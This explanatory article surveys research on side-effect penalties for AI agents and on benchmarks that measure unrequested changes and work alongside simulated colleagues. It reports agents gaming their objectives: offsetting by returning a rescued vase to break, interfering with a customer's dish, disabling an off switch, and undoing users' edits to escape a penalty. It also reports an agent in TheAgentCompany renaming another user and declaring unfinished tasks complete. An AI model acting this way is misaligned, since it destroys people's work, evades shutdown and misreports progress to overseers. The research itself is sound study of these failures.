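OpenAI's reward for leaving a user's edits in place protects one kind of state that the designers anticipated. Researchers have also looked for a general penalty that would discourage an agent from changing anything its task doesn't require it to change. They developed the main proposals between about 2016 and 2021, mostly in small grid-based games. Benchmarks for language-model agents now use simpler versions of the same idea.

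### Why a task reward ignores everything else

Suppose an agent has to correct a phone number in one of a company's 100 customer records, and its reward depends only on that number. As with EnvScaler's checks, the agent would get the same reward if it also deleted the next record. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) quotes an earlier point by Amodei and colleagues that an objective covering only one aspect of a large environment may implicitly express indifference to the others.

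When damage saves effort, the agent will prefer it. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) trained an agent to reach a goal with a box in the way. The agent lost a point for each step. The shortest route pushed the box into a corner, where nobody could get it out, and a slightly longer route left the box movable. Without a side-effect penalty, the agent learned to take the short route.

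### The penalty and its baseline

Krakovna and colleagues write the total reward as

r − β × d(s; s′)

where r is the reward for the task, s is the state that results from the agent's action, s′ is a baseline state for comparison, and d is the distance between the two. The number β sets how much the distance matters. An agent can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, so β must be low enough for the omelette to remain worth making. But it must be high enough that the agent won't smash a vase to save a few steps.

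One possible baseline is the starting state. Another, the inaction baseline, is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The two differ as soon as anyone else acts. Suppose a user changes three other records while the agent is correcting the phone number, and the distance is the number of records that differ from the baseline. The agent's own correction adds β in every case, so the table leaves it out.

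| Baseline | Agent leaves the user's changes | Agent undoes them |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 3β | 0 |
| State if the agent had done nothing | 0 | 3β |

The agent earns more by restoring the three old records if the baseline is the starting state. The penalty would therefore train it to destroy a user's work deliberately, whereas a lost update does so by accident. Krakovna and colleagues call this problem interference and tested for it in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer and the agent has to reach a goal square. The agent can get there equally fast with or without knocking the dish off the belt. The starting-state baseline taught it to remove the dish under two of the three distance measures they tried, because the customer eating the dish would be an irreversible change. The agent left the dish alone when trained with the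 inaction baseline.

The inaction baseline is harder to use because nobody observes what would have happened without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues calculated this baseline from a perfect model of their small games. In a training container with a scripted user, a developer could run the script in a second copy without the agent. This doesn't work with a live user, who can't repeat the same session and may react to what the agent does.

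Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline for measuring side effects. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road with coffee in the car. If the agent stopped steering, the car would crash and the coffee would spill, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling it while driving.

### Offsetting

The inaction baseline can also give an agent a reason to undo its own work. Suppose a nightly job is about to delete a customer's record and the agent's task is to save it. If the agent had done nothing, the record would be gone, so after saving it and collecting the reward, the agent receives a penalty at every later step while the record exists. It can stop the penalty by deleting the record itself.

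Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting, and they observed it in a game where the agent earned 50 points for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. Under several versions of the penalty that used the inaction baseline, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected the points and put it back to break.

A stepwise baseline avoids this by comparing the current state with the one that would exist if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Saving the record then incurs a penalty of β, and deleting it afterwards incurs another β. But a simple stepwise comparison misses delayed effects. If the agent schedules a job that will wipe the records at midnight, no record differs at that moment, and by midnight the job is already part of the baseline. To fix this, Krakovna and colleagues project both states into the future, with the agent idle, and compare the projections, which requires an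 even better model of the environment.

Some offsetting is desirable. An agent that has paid the wrong person should arrange a refund, but the stepwise penalty may count the refund as one more change. Flo's Alignment Newsletter summary describes a trade-off between penalising delayed effects and avoiding incentives to offset. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to put the vase back on the belt, but also gives the agent no incentive to stop an unwanted effect it has already set in motion.

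### Three ways to measure the damage

Counting changed records gives a corrected typo the same weight as a permanent deletion. Relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues' own proposal, measures how many possible states the agent has put out of reach. For every state it compares R(s′; x), how easily the agent could reach state x from the baseline, with R(s; x), how easily it could do so from the current state. The penalty is the average loss:

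d = (1/number of states) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

In a database of three records with no backup, each record is either present or permanently deleted, so there are eight possible states. The agent can reach all of them from the full database. Once it deletes one record, it can reach only the four states without that record. It has lost half of the states, so the penalty is 0.5. Deleting two records raises the penalty to 0.75, and deleting all three raises it to 0.875. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can still get back to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty of 1 in all three cases, so the agent would have no reason to spare the remaining records after the first deletion.

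If a backup could restore every record, this form of relative reachability would give a penalty of zero, which is too lenient. Railway recovered PocketOS's database, but the car rental companies still couldn't see their bookings on Saturday morning. A discounted form also counts the steps needed to reach each state, so it penalises even reversible damage.

The exact calculation is practical only in very small environments, because even a hundred records that are each present or absent have about 10^30 possible states. The measure also gives every state the same weight, although people care far more about some than others. And it considers only the agent's own future abilities, a limitation that Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues note about this line of work. An agent with administrator rights might be able to restore a file when the file's owner can't.

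Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replaces the list of states with a list of other goals. For each goal i, Q_i(s,a) is the most reward the agent could expect to earn towards that goal after taking action a in state s. The penalty adds up the differences between acting and doing nothing (a₀):

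Σ |Q_i(s,a) − Q_i(s,a₀)|

Suppose one of these goals is to export customer records, with one point for each record exported. If there are 100 records, deleting one lowers the attainable reward from 100 to 99 and adds 1 to the penalty. The designer doesn't need to know which goals matter. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the method produced cautious and effective behaviour even with randomly generated goals.

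The penalty applies to gains as well as losses. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which builds on the method, explains that this helps to avoid incentives to manipulate or preserve specific capabilities. In a game with an off switch, Krakovna and colleagues found that agents with the inaction baseline disabled the switch if relative reachability or attainable utility penalised only losses, but left it alone if the measure penalised any change. Penalising gains also discourages improvements, however. An agent that repairs a broken search function is penalised because the repair makes many goals easier to achieve. Like relative reachability, the method measures the agent's own abilities, so the agent could delete a user's notes without penalty if none of the chosen goals depended on them.

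Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues therefore add other actors' expected rewards to the agent's own, each weighted by a "caring coefficient" α. In one of their games, two agents each need the only key to a factory. If the first agent leaves with the key, it scores −24 and the second scores −123. If it returns the key, the scores are −25 and −33. Returning the key lowers the first agent's score by 1 and raises the second's by 90, so the first agent returns it once α is above 1/90. When α is above 1, it lets the second agent use the key first.

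This approach needs no baseline to protect the user's three records. The user would lose something if the agent undid the changes, so the agent would lose too. But the designer has to know what the others value or have a realistic estimate, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues do not say how to get one. People's rewards may also have different scales, which makes it hard to choose the coefficients. An agent can do harm in one way and make up for it in another. If the harm counts only when the episode ends, the agent may have a reason never to finish.

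### Checks for language-model agents

An office's software has far too many states for these exact calculations. Benchmark designers instead write checks on particular databases and events, and some developers use the results as training rewards.

AppWorld, a benchmark from 2024, simulates everyday apps such as a payment service and a music player. Its tests examine both the requested change and changes elsewhere. In one task, an agent must send payment requests to three colleagues who still owe their share of a dinner. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) reports that the tests check which database tables changed, whether the agent edited or deleted existing requests, and whether each new request matches an expected share.

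Abrich audited these tests by altering correct solutions to 48 tasks, three variants of each of 16 templates. The tests rejected all 168 runs with missing or wrong work. He then repeated the last write of each correct solution. In 33 tasks the repetition added nothing that AppWorld's counters recorded. In the other 15 it changed the data, and the tests caught nine of these runs and passed six. In the dinner task, one colleague received a second request and a second notification, but the tests compared requests by recipient and did not count them. After one check on the count was added to each of the two affected templates, the tests caught all six duplicates and still passed the correct runs.

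Abrich designed the edits after reading the tests, and the variants of a template nearly always get the same result, so the nine and the six are not a detection rate. But duplicates do occur in practice. In 29 of 249 earlier AppWorld runs that created a payment request, the agent sent the same request twice, though all 29 runs failed the tests. Li's *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) studied what agents do when they can't tell whether a write has gone through. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), leading agents repeated the write in 56% to 74% of episodes in which the first attempt was still in progress or the request had arrived twice.

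Three reinforcement learning methods from 2026 calculate their rewards from AppWorld's tests, which makes the tests a side-effect penalty in training. CANOPY gives a reward of 1 only if every test passes, so one detected side effect loses the agent the whole reward. Entropy-Preserving RL rewards the share of tests passed, so with ten tests, a side effect that fails one of them would lower the reward by 0.1. None of the three penalizes a duplicate write that the tests miss. Abrich did not train a model, so we don't know whether training would make duplicates more common. He proposes training one model on the original tests and another on the repaired ones, then counting each model's duplicate writes.

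*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) instead specifies events that must happen, called milestones, and events that must not, called minefields. The score is how closely the agent matches the milestones, or 0 if any forbidden event occurs. In one scenario, the agent has to calculate the time until a date but cannot find out the current time. Calling the function that subtracts two times is forbidden, because the agent could only have made up the current time.

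As this example suggests, Lu and colleagues mainly use forbidden events to catch agents that make up information when a task is impossible. Another of their checks, the guardrail, detects any change to a chosen database between two milestones and is closer to a side-effect penalty. Both checks require a designer to foresee what could go wrong. Two experts wrote and tested the 1,032 scenarios, and Lu and colleagues say this work took many iterations and limits how far the benchmark can grow. Abrich reports that Sun (2026) made 110 harmful alterations to correct final states in AppWorld, ToolSandbox and a third benchmark. The graders missed ten, all of them unrequested changes in ToolSandbox.

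### How often agents change too much

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduced SABENCH, a benchmark that mainly measures unrequested changes. Each of its 201 tasks involves email, calendars or support tickets and comes with a list of the writes the user has authorised. The grader counts every successful write in the agent's record that is not on the list, apart from minor bookkeeping.

Across 11 models, agents made unauthorised writes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. A test that checked only the goal would have missed the writes in those runs. The rates for individual models ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Task success predicted these rates poorly. GPT-5.4 achieved the goal in 88.1% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 87.6%, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised writes in 7.5% of runs and DeepSeek in 23.9%.

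Much of the problem came from ambiguous requests, such as one to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when there are two. The agents had instructions to ask in such cases, but acted without asking in 38.8% of these runs. Ambiguous tasks also inflate the 12.8%, because they have no goal to check and so always count as successes. In the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised write. The overall rate of 15.2% also depends on a strict definition of permission, and falls to 7.6% if only writes visible outside the organisation count.

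Telling agents to get confirmation reduced unauthorised writes by 52% to 71% in three models, but lowered their success rates by 13 to 17 percentage points. A developer who penalises side effects heavily should expect a similar loss, since an agent can avoid most of them by doing less.

### Can a full comparison replace the list?

The main objection to all these checks is that nobody can list every piece of state that other people care about. Abrich found an example in an old run where the agent was asked to add songs to a queue. It added them but also started playing music. Both the original tests and his repaired version passed the run, because neither covered playback.

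A program can check for side effects without a list of things to protect by comparing the complete state before and after the run. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) does this for copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. Its program records all the database tables at the start and the end, then works out what the agent added, deleted and modified. A single unexplained change reduces the score for the task to zero.

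The reply works best when a task requires no changes, such as a request for information, because every write is then unrequested. On such tasks, *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) found unrequested writes in 9 of 465 runs by an agent that used a command line and in 2 of 466 by an agent with a fixed set of tools.

Most tasks require changes. In one Agent-Diff task, a user has two copies of a text file about Argentina's economic crisis and wants the agent to delete the misfiled copy and tag the other. A comparison without a list of expected changes would count both the deletion and the tag as damage, and give the best score to an agent that did nothing.

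Adjusting β does not solve this. Suppose a task earns 1 point and requires changes to 40 records. The agent will do the task only if 40β is less than 1, so β must be below 0.025. The penalty for overwriting three of a colleague's records is then less than 0.075, which the agent would accept if overwriting them made success slightly more likely.

Pysklo and colleagues therefore have to list the changes that the task calls for, which is much easier than listing everything worth protecting, because the designer knows the task. The comparison still needs care, because some fields, such as the time of the last edit, change automatically and have to be ignored, and many tasks have several acceptable results. The Thinkingbox benchmark, described in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), compares the final database with a prepared correct state in each of 507 cases, and adds other checks for requirements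 that can't be checked from the database.

Comparing two snapshots also misses anything that happens between them and leaves no trace. An agent could give an outsider access to a confidential file and withdraw it a minute later. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) found that the final state matched the initial state in nine of 206 tasks that involve writing data. Snapshots also omit effects that the test environment does not simulate. Pysklo and colleagues treat notifications as irrelevant to the evaluation, but the colleague who received two payment requests would probably have noticed the second.

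Each Agent-Diff run has an isolated environment, so any difference between the snapshots comes from the agent. If a user changed three of 100 records during the run, the comparison would report three unexplained changes and the agent would score zero, which it could avoid by undoing the user's work. A full comparison of before and after therefore brings back the interference problem, because it uses the starting state as its baseline.

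A designer who scripts the user can add the three changes to the expected result, much as SWE-Shift's preservation checks protect a colleague's edits. On a live system, where nobody knows the user's changes in advance, the method in *Task Success Is Not Enough* works better because it counts only the agent's own writes. An agent that leaves the user's three records alone adds nothing to the count, while one that undoes the changes adds three unauthorised writes. The result matches the inaction baseline, but nobody has to work out what would have happened without the agent. The method does depend on a log that attributes every write to the right actor. If the agent changes one record and an automated rule then updates 50 others, the log may attribute those 50 changes to the rule.

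## Gaia2 and TheAgentCompany: simulated colleagues and events the agent did not cause

In a simulation, the designer decides what everyone except the agent does, so they can easily log who changed what. It is harder to make the simulated colleagues behave the same way in every run. If they don't, one agent may outscore another only because its colleagues were more helpful or its interruptions came at better moments.

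### How to repeat an interruption

In the settings file example, the agent read the file, and two minutes later a user changed the timeout to 60. A test program can reproduce this with a simulated clock that starts at 10:00 in every run and triggers the change at 10:02. Letting the clock run while the model reasons is realistic, but it means that fast and slow models face different problems. A model that takes four minutes will overwrite the user's change, while one that takes a minute will save its own edit before the change happens.

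The program can instead wait for a condition before making the change, such as the agent reading the file. Every agent that reads the file then encounters the conflict, however fast it works. SWE-Touch triggers its edits in a similar way. The drawback is that the change never happens if the agent doesn't open the file.

A script can't answer questions that its designer did not foresee, so for conversations designers use a language model to play a person. The model is given a description of who the person is, what they want and what they know. The agent can't see this description and has to ask for whatever it needs. Using the same model and description each time keeps the person roughly constant, but the wording of a reply can vary, and one different answer can change what the agent does from then on.

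Repeating the same events exactly does not guarantee the same score. In *SCLATE*, Jung, Salekin and colleagues (2026) at Apple rebuilt Meta's benchmark Gaia2 on their own platform. They ran 50 scenarios with Claude Haiku 4.5, seven times on each of three systems. Every scheduled event arrived on time on all three, but two runs of the same scenario still sometimes ended differently. This happened about as often within one system as between Apple's and the original. The variation presumably comes from the model's own choices and from the language model that judges part of the result.

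### Gaia2: a phone on which things keep happening

Gaia2 runs on a simulated smartphone with 12 apps, such as email, chat, a calendar and a taxi service, which give the agent 101 tools. Meta released it in September 2025 with ARE (Agents Research Environments), a platform on which others can build similar simulations, and described both in *ARE* (2025). The later *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,120 scenarios on ten phones, each with invented but consistent data for one person.

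ARE treats everything that happens as an event and records whether the agent, the user or the environment caused it. A designer can schedule an event to occur at a fixed time, after another event, or when a condition holds. In one scenario, a user wants the family's streaming password, so the agent asks the user's mother for it in the chat app. The user then asks the agent to forward the password to his father as soon as it arrives, and the agent starts looking for the reply in the chat. The mother sends it by email instead. To succeed, the agent has to notice the email, stop searching the chat and forward the password.

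The clock runs while the model is thinking. New notifications enter the model's context only before each step, so if a friend cancels a meeting while the model is composing an invitation to it, the invitation still goes out. This is a stale read, which the model can't avoid within that step. By default, the agent gets a notification when a message arrives, or when someone changes the calendar or cancels a ride. The default scenarios therefore mostly test how agents respond to announced changes. At the lowest notification setting, only the user's own messages reach the agent automatically, and it has to check the apps for everything else.

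To score a run, a program compares the agent's write actions with a list prepared by human annotators. The agent can make any number of read actions, but it must use each writing tool the right number of times and with the right identifiers. A language model judges flexible text, such as the wording of an email. Order matters only where one action depends on another, and some actions have a deadline. A duplicate message would fail this check, whereas duplicate payment requests passed some of AppWorld's tests. Froger and colleagues compared the program's verdicts with human labels for 450 runs and found 98% agreement. A language model judging alone agreed with the labels in 72% of runs, and only 53% of the runs it passed should have passed.

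The table shows the success rates of five models, in percent. Execution tasks, such as adding a year to the age of every young contact, require many changes but contain no surprises. Adaptability tasks include a change that the agent must respond to. Time tasks have deadlines, and Noise adds random tool failures and irrelevant events such as spam.

| Model | Overall | Execution | Adaptability | Time | Noise |
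|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 42.1 | 69.2 | 40.4 | 0.0 | 35.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking | 37.8 | 62.1 | 42.1 | 8.5 | 31.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8 | 39.2 | 17.5 | 7.3 | 20.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 20.1 | 34.2 | 24.0 | 0.8 | 18.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.4 | 13.8 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 6.2 |

All the models did worse on Adaptability than on Execution. The two groups contain different tasks, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the change the way SWE-Shift's saved states do.

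GPT-5 failed every Time task because it reasoned for too long. When Froger and colleagues stopped the clock during its reasoning, its success rate rose from 0.0% to 34.4%. With minimal reasoning and the clock running, it scored 5.2% on Time tasks, but its Execution score fell to 31.9%. More reasoning improved the model's work but made it more likely to finish too late, much as in the arcade games that kept moving while the model reasoned.

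These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their overall scores are a poor guide to how current agents perform. Agents based on GPT-6 Astra have since passed nearly all the cases in OpenAI's own test of announced changes, which suggests that the best models no longer have serious trouble reacting to a clear notification.

In Gaia2's Agent2Agent scenarios, other agents control some of the apps, and the main agent has to send them requests. Teams in which Claude 4 Sonnet played every role succeeded in 29.3% of these scenarios, teams made up entirely of Llama 4 Maverick in 8.5%, and the two mixed teams in 16.2% and 18.3%. Replacing Claude with Llama in either role therefore lowered the success rate by 11 to 13 percentage points. But the app agents act only on request and then report back, so they never surprise the main agent the way programmers working on the same code can surprise each other.

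The check on write actions gives a clear pass or fail, so it can also serve as a reward. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) trained on 458 Gaia2 scenarios and tested on 189 from different phones. Testing on new phones shows whether an agent copes with unfamiliar people and data, but not whether it copes with other software, because all the phones have the same apps. *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) used the platform for agents that learn from records of their earlier attempts.

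### TheAgentCompany: colleagues who answer messages

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) had already placed agents in a simulated software firm with its own websites for code, documents, project plans and chat. Its employees are language models, each with a name, a role and a list of responsibilities. Some tasks can't be done from the files alone, so the agent has to find the right person on the chat service and ask.

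The 175 tasks in TheAgentCompany include programming, personnel and finance work. Each task has several checkpoints worth points. The partial score is half the share of points earned, plus 0.5 if the agent passes every checkpoint. An agent that earns four of eight points scores 0.25, and one that earns all eight scores 1.

In a later version of the paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, completing 30.3% of the tasks with an average score of 39.3%. Most models struggled with tasks that involved the chat service. They also did worse on administrative and financial work than on programming, although many people would find programming harder. Xu and colleagues suspect this is because model developers concentrate on coding and have little access to companies' private administrative data.

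Some of the failures were social. In one task, an agent asked a colleague, Alex, whom it should introduce itself to next. Alex recommended Chen Xinyi from the frontend team, but the agent declared the task finished without contacting her. In another, an agent couldn't find the person it had to question, so it gave a different user that person's name. In a real company, this would have damaged a record that everyone else relies on.

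The paper's scores only cover models up to early 2025. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) later built another benchmark on the same services and simulated employees. For the strongest 2026 models, the closest evidence comes from SWE-CoWork, the simulated company in which even the leading models completed few assignments. Its tasks are too different for its results to be compared with Gemini's 30.3%, and gathering requirements from colleagues was only part of what made them difficult.

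The colleagues in TheAgentCompany mainly provide information. An agent can fail by not asking them, but the test gives it little reason to protect their work.

### τ²-bench: the user controls half the system

A simulated user can also control part of the environment. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) introduced a telecom test in which a customer's phone has stopped working properly. The agent can change the customer's account, but only the customer can change settings on the phone. To get mobile data working abroad, for example, the agent may have to enable roaming on the account and the customer may have to turn off airplane mode. The agent passes the test if the phone works at the end.

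Barres and colleagues also had the agent operate the phone without a user. Having to guide a user instead lowered the success rate of GPT-4.1 by 18 points and that of o4-mini by 25. Sharing control explains only part of the drop, because the agent working alone also received a summary of the problem and the criteria for success, which it otherwise had to work out in conversation. The simulated user also makes mistakes, which made the task impossible in 6% of the telecom conversations that people checked.

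That error rate is low for a simulated user. In the airline tasks, where the user can only talk, 13% of conversations contained such an error. The phone keeps the simulated customer consistent because its settings determine what it shows, so the language model doesn't have to invent an answer. An environment where simulated people act on real files could be more reliable for the same reason.

However, the agent and the user take turns. Neither can change anything while the other is acting, so the lost update in the settings file could not happen here.

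### One agent with several users

When two people share an agent, they may want different things. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that developers train models to serve one person at a time. Training conversations usually have a single user role, so messages from several people have to go into one block of text with names attached. Training on human preferences then typically gives each response a single score for quality, with no record of who benefits.

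Yang and colleagues tested 26 models in three situations. In the first, a chief executive orders work on a new model to stop while an engineer asks the agent to continue, and the agent must follow the person with more authority. In the second, the agent may reveal confidential data, such as salaries, only to authorised staff. In the third, it has to find a meeting time without guessing when people are free. Models followed instructions less reliably when users disagreed, leaked more private information as conversations went on, and sometimes scheduled a meeting before they knew everyone's availability.

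The failures are real, but the experiment doesn't show that the training format caused them, because Yang and colleagues didn't train a model in any other format. A single number is not an obstacle in itself, since their own formula for a good decision also produces one, a weighted sum of the benefits to each user. A lack of training conversations with several people is a more plausible cause.

The tests also include clear rules about rank and access. If two programmers of equal rank share a settings file and one wants 4 retries while the other wants 5, these rules don't help, and the agent has to get them to agree.

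### Training environments with simulated co-workers

In 2026, researchers began to publish training environments in which other people change the workspace. The largest is Alibaba's *Cowork-Gym* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an automatically generated set of 64,888 tasks from office work, programming and other fields. The simulated user has a private goal and a plan for when to intervene. For instance, the user may replace a table after the agent has finished a first analysis of it, and the agent must then notice which of its results are out of date.

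Zou and colleagues first trained three Qwen models to imitate successful runs, then used reinforcement learning on 2,873 of the environments. Some training runs included only the user's opening request, while in others the user came back with further messages or edits. The average score on six other benchmarks rose by 4.1 to 8.7 points. A comparison with the 27-billion-parameter model shows that most of this improvement didn't depend on the user's interventions.

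| Training runs | ClawEval, average score | ClawMark, average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 73.1 | 62.3 |
| Opening request only | 84.1 | 69.3 |
| Both types | 85.1 | 72.5 |

Adding runs with a returning user to the training data raised the score by one point on ClawEval and 3.2 on ClawMark. Such runs would be expected to help on ClawMark, because its tasks run over several turns and the state of the services changes between turns. The gain there is the best evidence so far that this kind of practice carries over to tasks from another source. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the user's edits from that of the user's messages, and the model trained on both types of run also had more varied examples. On a third benchmark, the share of tasks passed fell from 83.3% to 81.6% with these runs added.

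Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CoworkEnv*, trained a small model on demonstrations of office tasks, some of them conversations with a simulated user. Its Claw-Eval score rose from 46.6 to 64.1 overall, and by 31.9 points on multi-turn tasks. Their evidence for reinforcement learning is weaker because they report only that rewards rose on the training tasks. Jung and colleagues trained a small model on a platform that mixes scheduled events with the agent's own background jobs and skips idle time. The model's accuracy on unfamiliar tasks from a simulated 30-day work schedule improved by up to 11.8 points, though they were mainly studying how agents use memory.

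### The argument for such training

The case for putting other people into training rests on four claims:

1. At work, other actors change the state that agents rely on.
2. Agents often handle these changes badly.
3. They do so because they rarely met such changes in training.
4. Practice with simulated people will help them with real ones.

Other people change shared files, and SWE-Shift and SWE-Touch provide good evidence that agents often cope badly with these changes, though how badly depends on the model and the kind of change.

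The claim about the cause is the weakest, since the gains from practice in Cowork-Gym don't show what caused the problem. But a developer doesn't need this claim. If practice makes agents better at working with people, it is worth having even if the original weakness had another cause.

The evidence on transfer to real people is mixed. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers were easier to work with than the people. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people, and almost never wrote a short message. Simulated customers also tended to give all the details at once and to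 complain less when something went wrong.

An agent trained with such partners may learn habits that work only with them. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this with 283 people and small chat models in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained one assistant with a language model prompted to act like a user. This assistant earned higher rewards in training, but people preferred it to the untrained assistant only 51% of the time, no better than chance. They trained another assistant with a simulated user that had learned from real conversations, and people preferred that assistant to the untrained one 58% of the time.

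A better simulated user can fix part of the problem, at least in chat, but it is less clear how to build one for agents. The four specialised simulators that Zhou and colleagues tested behaved no more like people than the best general models did, perhaps because they were poor at following complex instructions. A prompt that described how people behave made GPT-5 mini less realistic overall. Logs of real programming sessions, such as those in SWE-chat, might be better training material for a simulated colleague, though they don't record exactly when the user typed each line.

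For shared state, the user's tone may not matter much. A changed timeout is the same change whether a polite or an irritable person made it, and Suh and colleagues found no significant difference between their two trained assistants on coding questions. The timing and content of edits matter more. Real people leave files half-finished, change things without mentioning it and come back an hour later. In Cowork-Gym, the user's edits to source data arrive just before the user's next message. An agent could learn from this to reread files whenever the user speaks and to rely on its old copy the rest of the time. Varying the timing and leaving some edits unannounced would make this habit less useful. Suh and colleagues also suggest an easy way to look for warning signs, which is to test the agent with a simulated user that was not used in training. Their assistant trained with the less realistic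 simulated user did much worse in that test.

### Noise and cost

Other people's random behaviour also makes rewards harder to learn from. Suppose that checking a file before writing raises an agent's success rate from 50% to 60%. If a colleague's mistakes ruin half of all attempts whatever the agent does, the rates fall to 25% and 30%. The difference is halved, and detecting it with the same confidence takes about three times as many attempts.

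The usual remedy would be to give all attempts at one task the same interruptions and vary the interruptions only between tasks. If a colleague's mistake then ruins all eight attempts, they all score 0, which is also the average, so the algorithm learns nothing from them. This wastes computing time but doesn't teach the agent anything false. Zou and colleagues leave out such groups. The remedy works less well when a language model plays the colleague, because it has to respond to eight attempts that develop differently. Some of what looks like noise is also something the agent should learn from. If the agent could have saved the user's edit by rereading the file but didn't, it should lose the reward.

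Simulated people also take money and time. In τ²-bench, with GPT-4.1 in both roles, the simulated user cost $0.059 per task and the agent $0.086, so the user made up about 40% of the total. Building TheAgentCompany took about 3,000 hours of work, or 17 hours per task. Automatic generation is far cheaper per task, but Zou and colleagues had to discard more than two-thirds of their collected runs because the records were faulty, the task had failed or the agent had made unsupported claims. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), describes the same trade-off for simulated environments in general, where cheaper training data tend to be less realistic.

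Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated people for broad comparisons, then having real people complete a smaller set of tasks to see whether the results hold. To apply this to shared state, researchers could have programmers work on one project with two versions of the same model, only one of which had trained with simulated colleagues, and count how many of the programmers' edits survive.

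## CooperBench: two agents add features to one codebase

The simulated colleagues in Gaia2 and TheAgentCompany mostly answer questions or follow a script. In the benchmark *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the colleague is another coding agent with its own task. Each of the two agents adds one new feature to the same open-source project, and tests then check whether both features work in the combined program. Pairs of agents succeeded about half as often as a single agent adding both features.

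### Two containers and one merge

Khatua and colleagues started from 34 real contributions to 12 libraries written in Python, TypeScript, Go and Rust. For each contribution, they devised other features that a team might want at the same time, for a total of 199 features. Each of the 652 tasks pairs two features from the same group. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines.

For every group, the researchers also wrote a joint solution that contains all the features and passes all the tests, so every task can be solved. But in 77.3% of tasks, the reference solutions for the two features conflict with each other.

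One pair concerns Pillow, a library for working with images. One agent has to make sure an image can still be edited after saving, and the other has to back up any file that a save would overwrite. Both need to change the `save` function. Suppose the first agent adds its step at the end of the function, and the second adds code that can return early. Git may merge the two changes without reporting a conflict, but the function will sometimes return before it reaches the first agent's step. In the paper's illustration of this pair, the first agent asks the second not to return before the end of the function, and the second updates its code.

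Each run proceeds as follows:

1. Each agent gets its own container with the same version of the project and a description of its own feature. It can't see its partner's description or files.
2. The agents work at the same time, with up to 100 actions each. They can send messages, which appear automatically in the partner's next prompt.
3. When both have finished, a program merges their changes with git. If the result doesn't pass the tests, the program tries keeping both agents' lines wherever they conflict, and then tries a small language model trained to resolve trivial conflicts.
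4. The run succeeds if the merged code passes the tests for both features.

### What the 25%, 30% and 50% refer to

| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 28.1% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 25.8% | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36.2% | 14.0% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 21.6% | 13.3% | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6.3% | 4.6% | 27% |

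The paper's often-quoted 25% is a rounded success rate for pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents. Khatua and colleagues describe it as around 50% lower than the rate for one agent, though their counts give drops of 42% and 45%. The abstract says that agents do 30% worse on average when they work together, but no average calculated from the published counts is 30%. Across all five models, pairs succeeded 46% less often than single agents, or 41% less often after adjusting for task difficulty. The average drop was about 15 percentage points. The abstract of a later version, presented at a conference in October 2026, gives the drop as "at least 30%", which fits the counts.

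The loss was largest on tasks of medium difficulty. Limited coding ability can't explain the loss, since one agent working alone has to write the same two features. In a more direct test added in the later version, the best models failed about half the time when working together, even on pairs where each agent could write its own feature.

### Why messages didn't raise success

Agents spent up to 20% of their actions on messages, but they succeeded no more often than agents that couldn't send any. With git's ordinary merge alone, messages did help GPT-5 pairs, which succeeded in 20.4% of tasks with them and 13.9% without. The benefit disappeared once the merge program could also keep both agents' lines, when the rates were 26.6% and 26.7%. Messages helped the agents avoid editing the same lines. The automatic merge could fix many of those conflicts anyway, but it couldn't resolve disagreements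 about what the code should do.

In one failed task, two agents each had to add an option to the `groupby` function in Jinja, a library for text templates. The function sorts items into groups, such as users by city. One agent's option, `case_sensitive`, treats "CA" and "ca" as different cities and is off by default. The other agent's option, `reverse`, lists the groups in descending order. Both options belong in the function's list of parameters, so the agents had to edit the same place.

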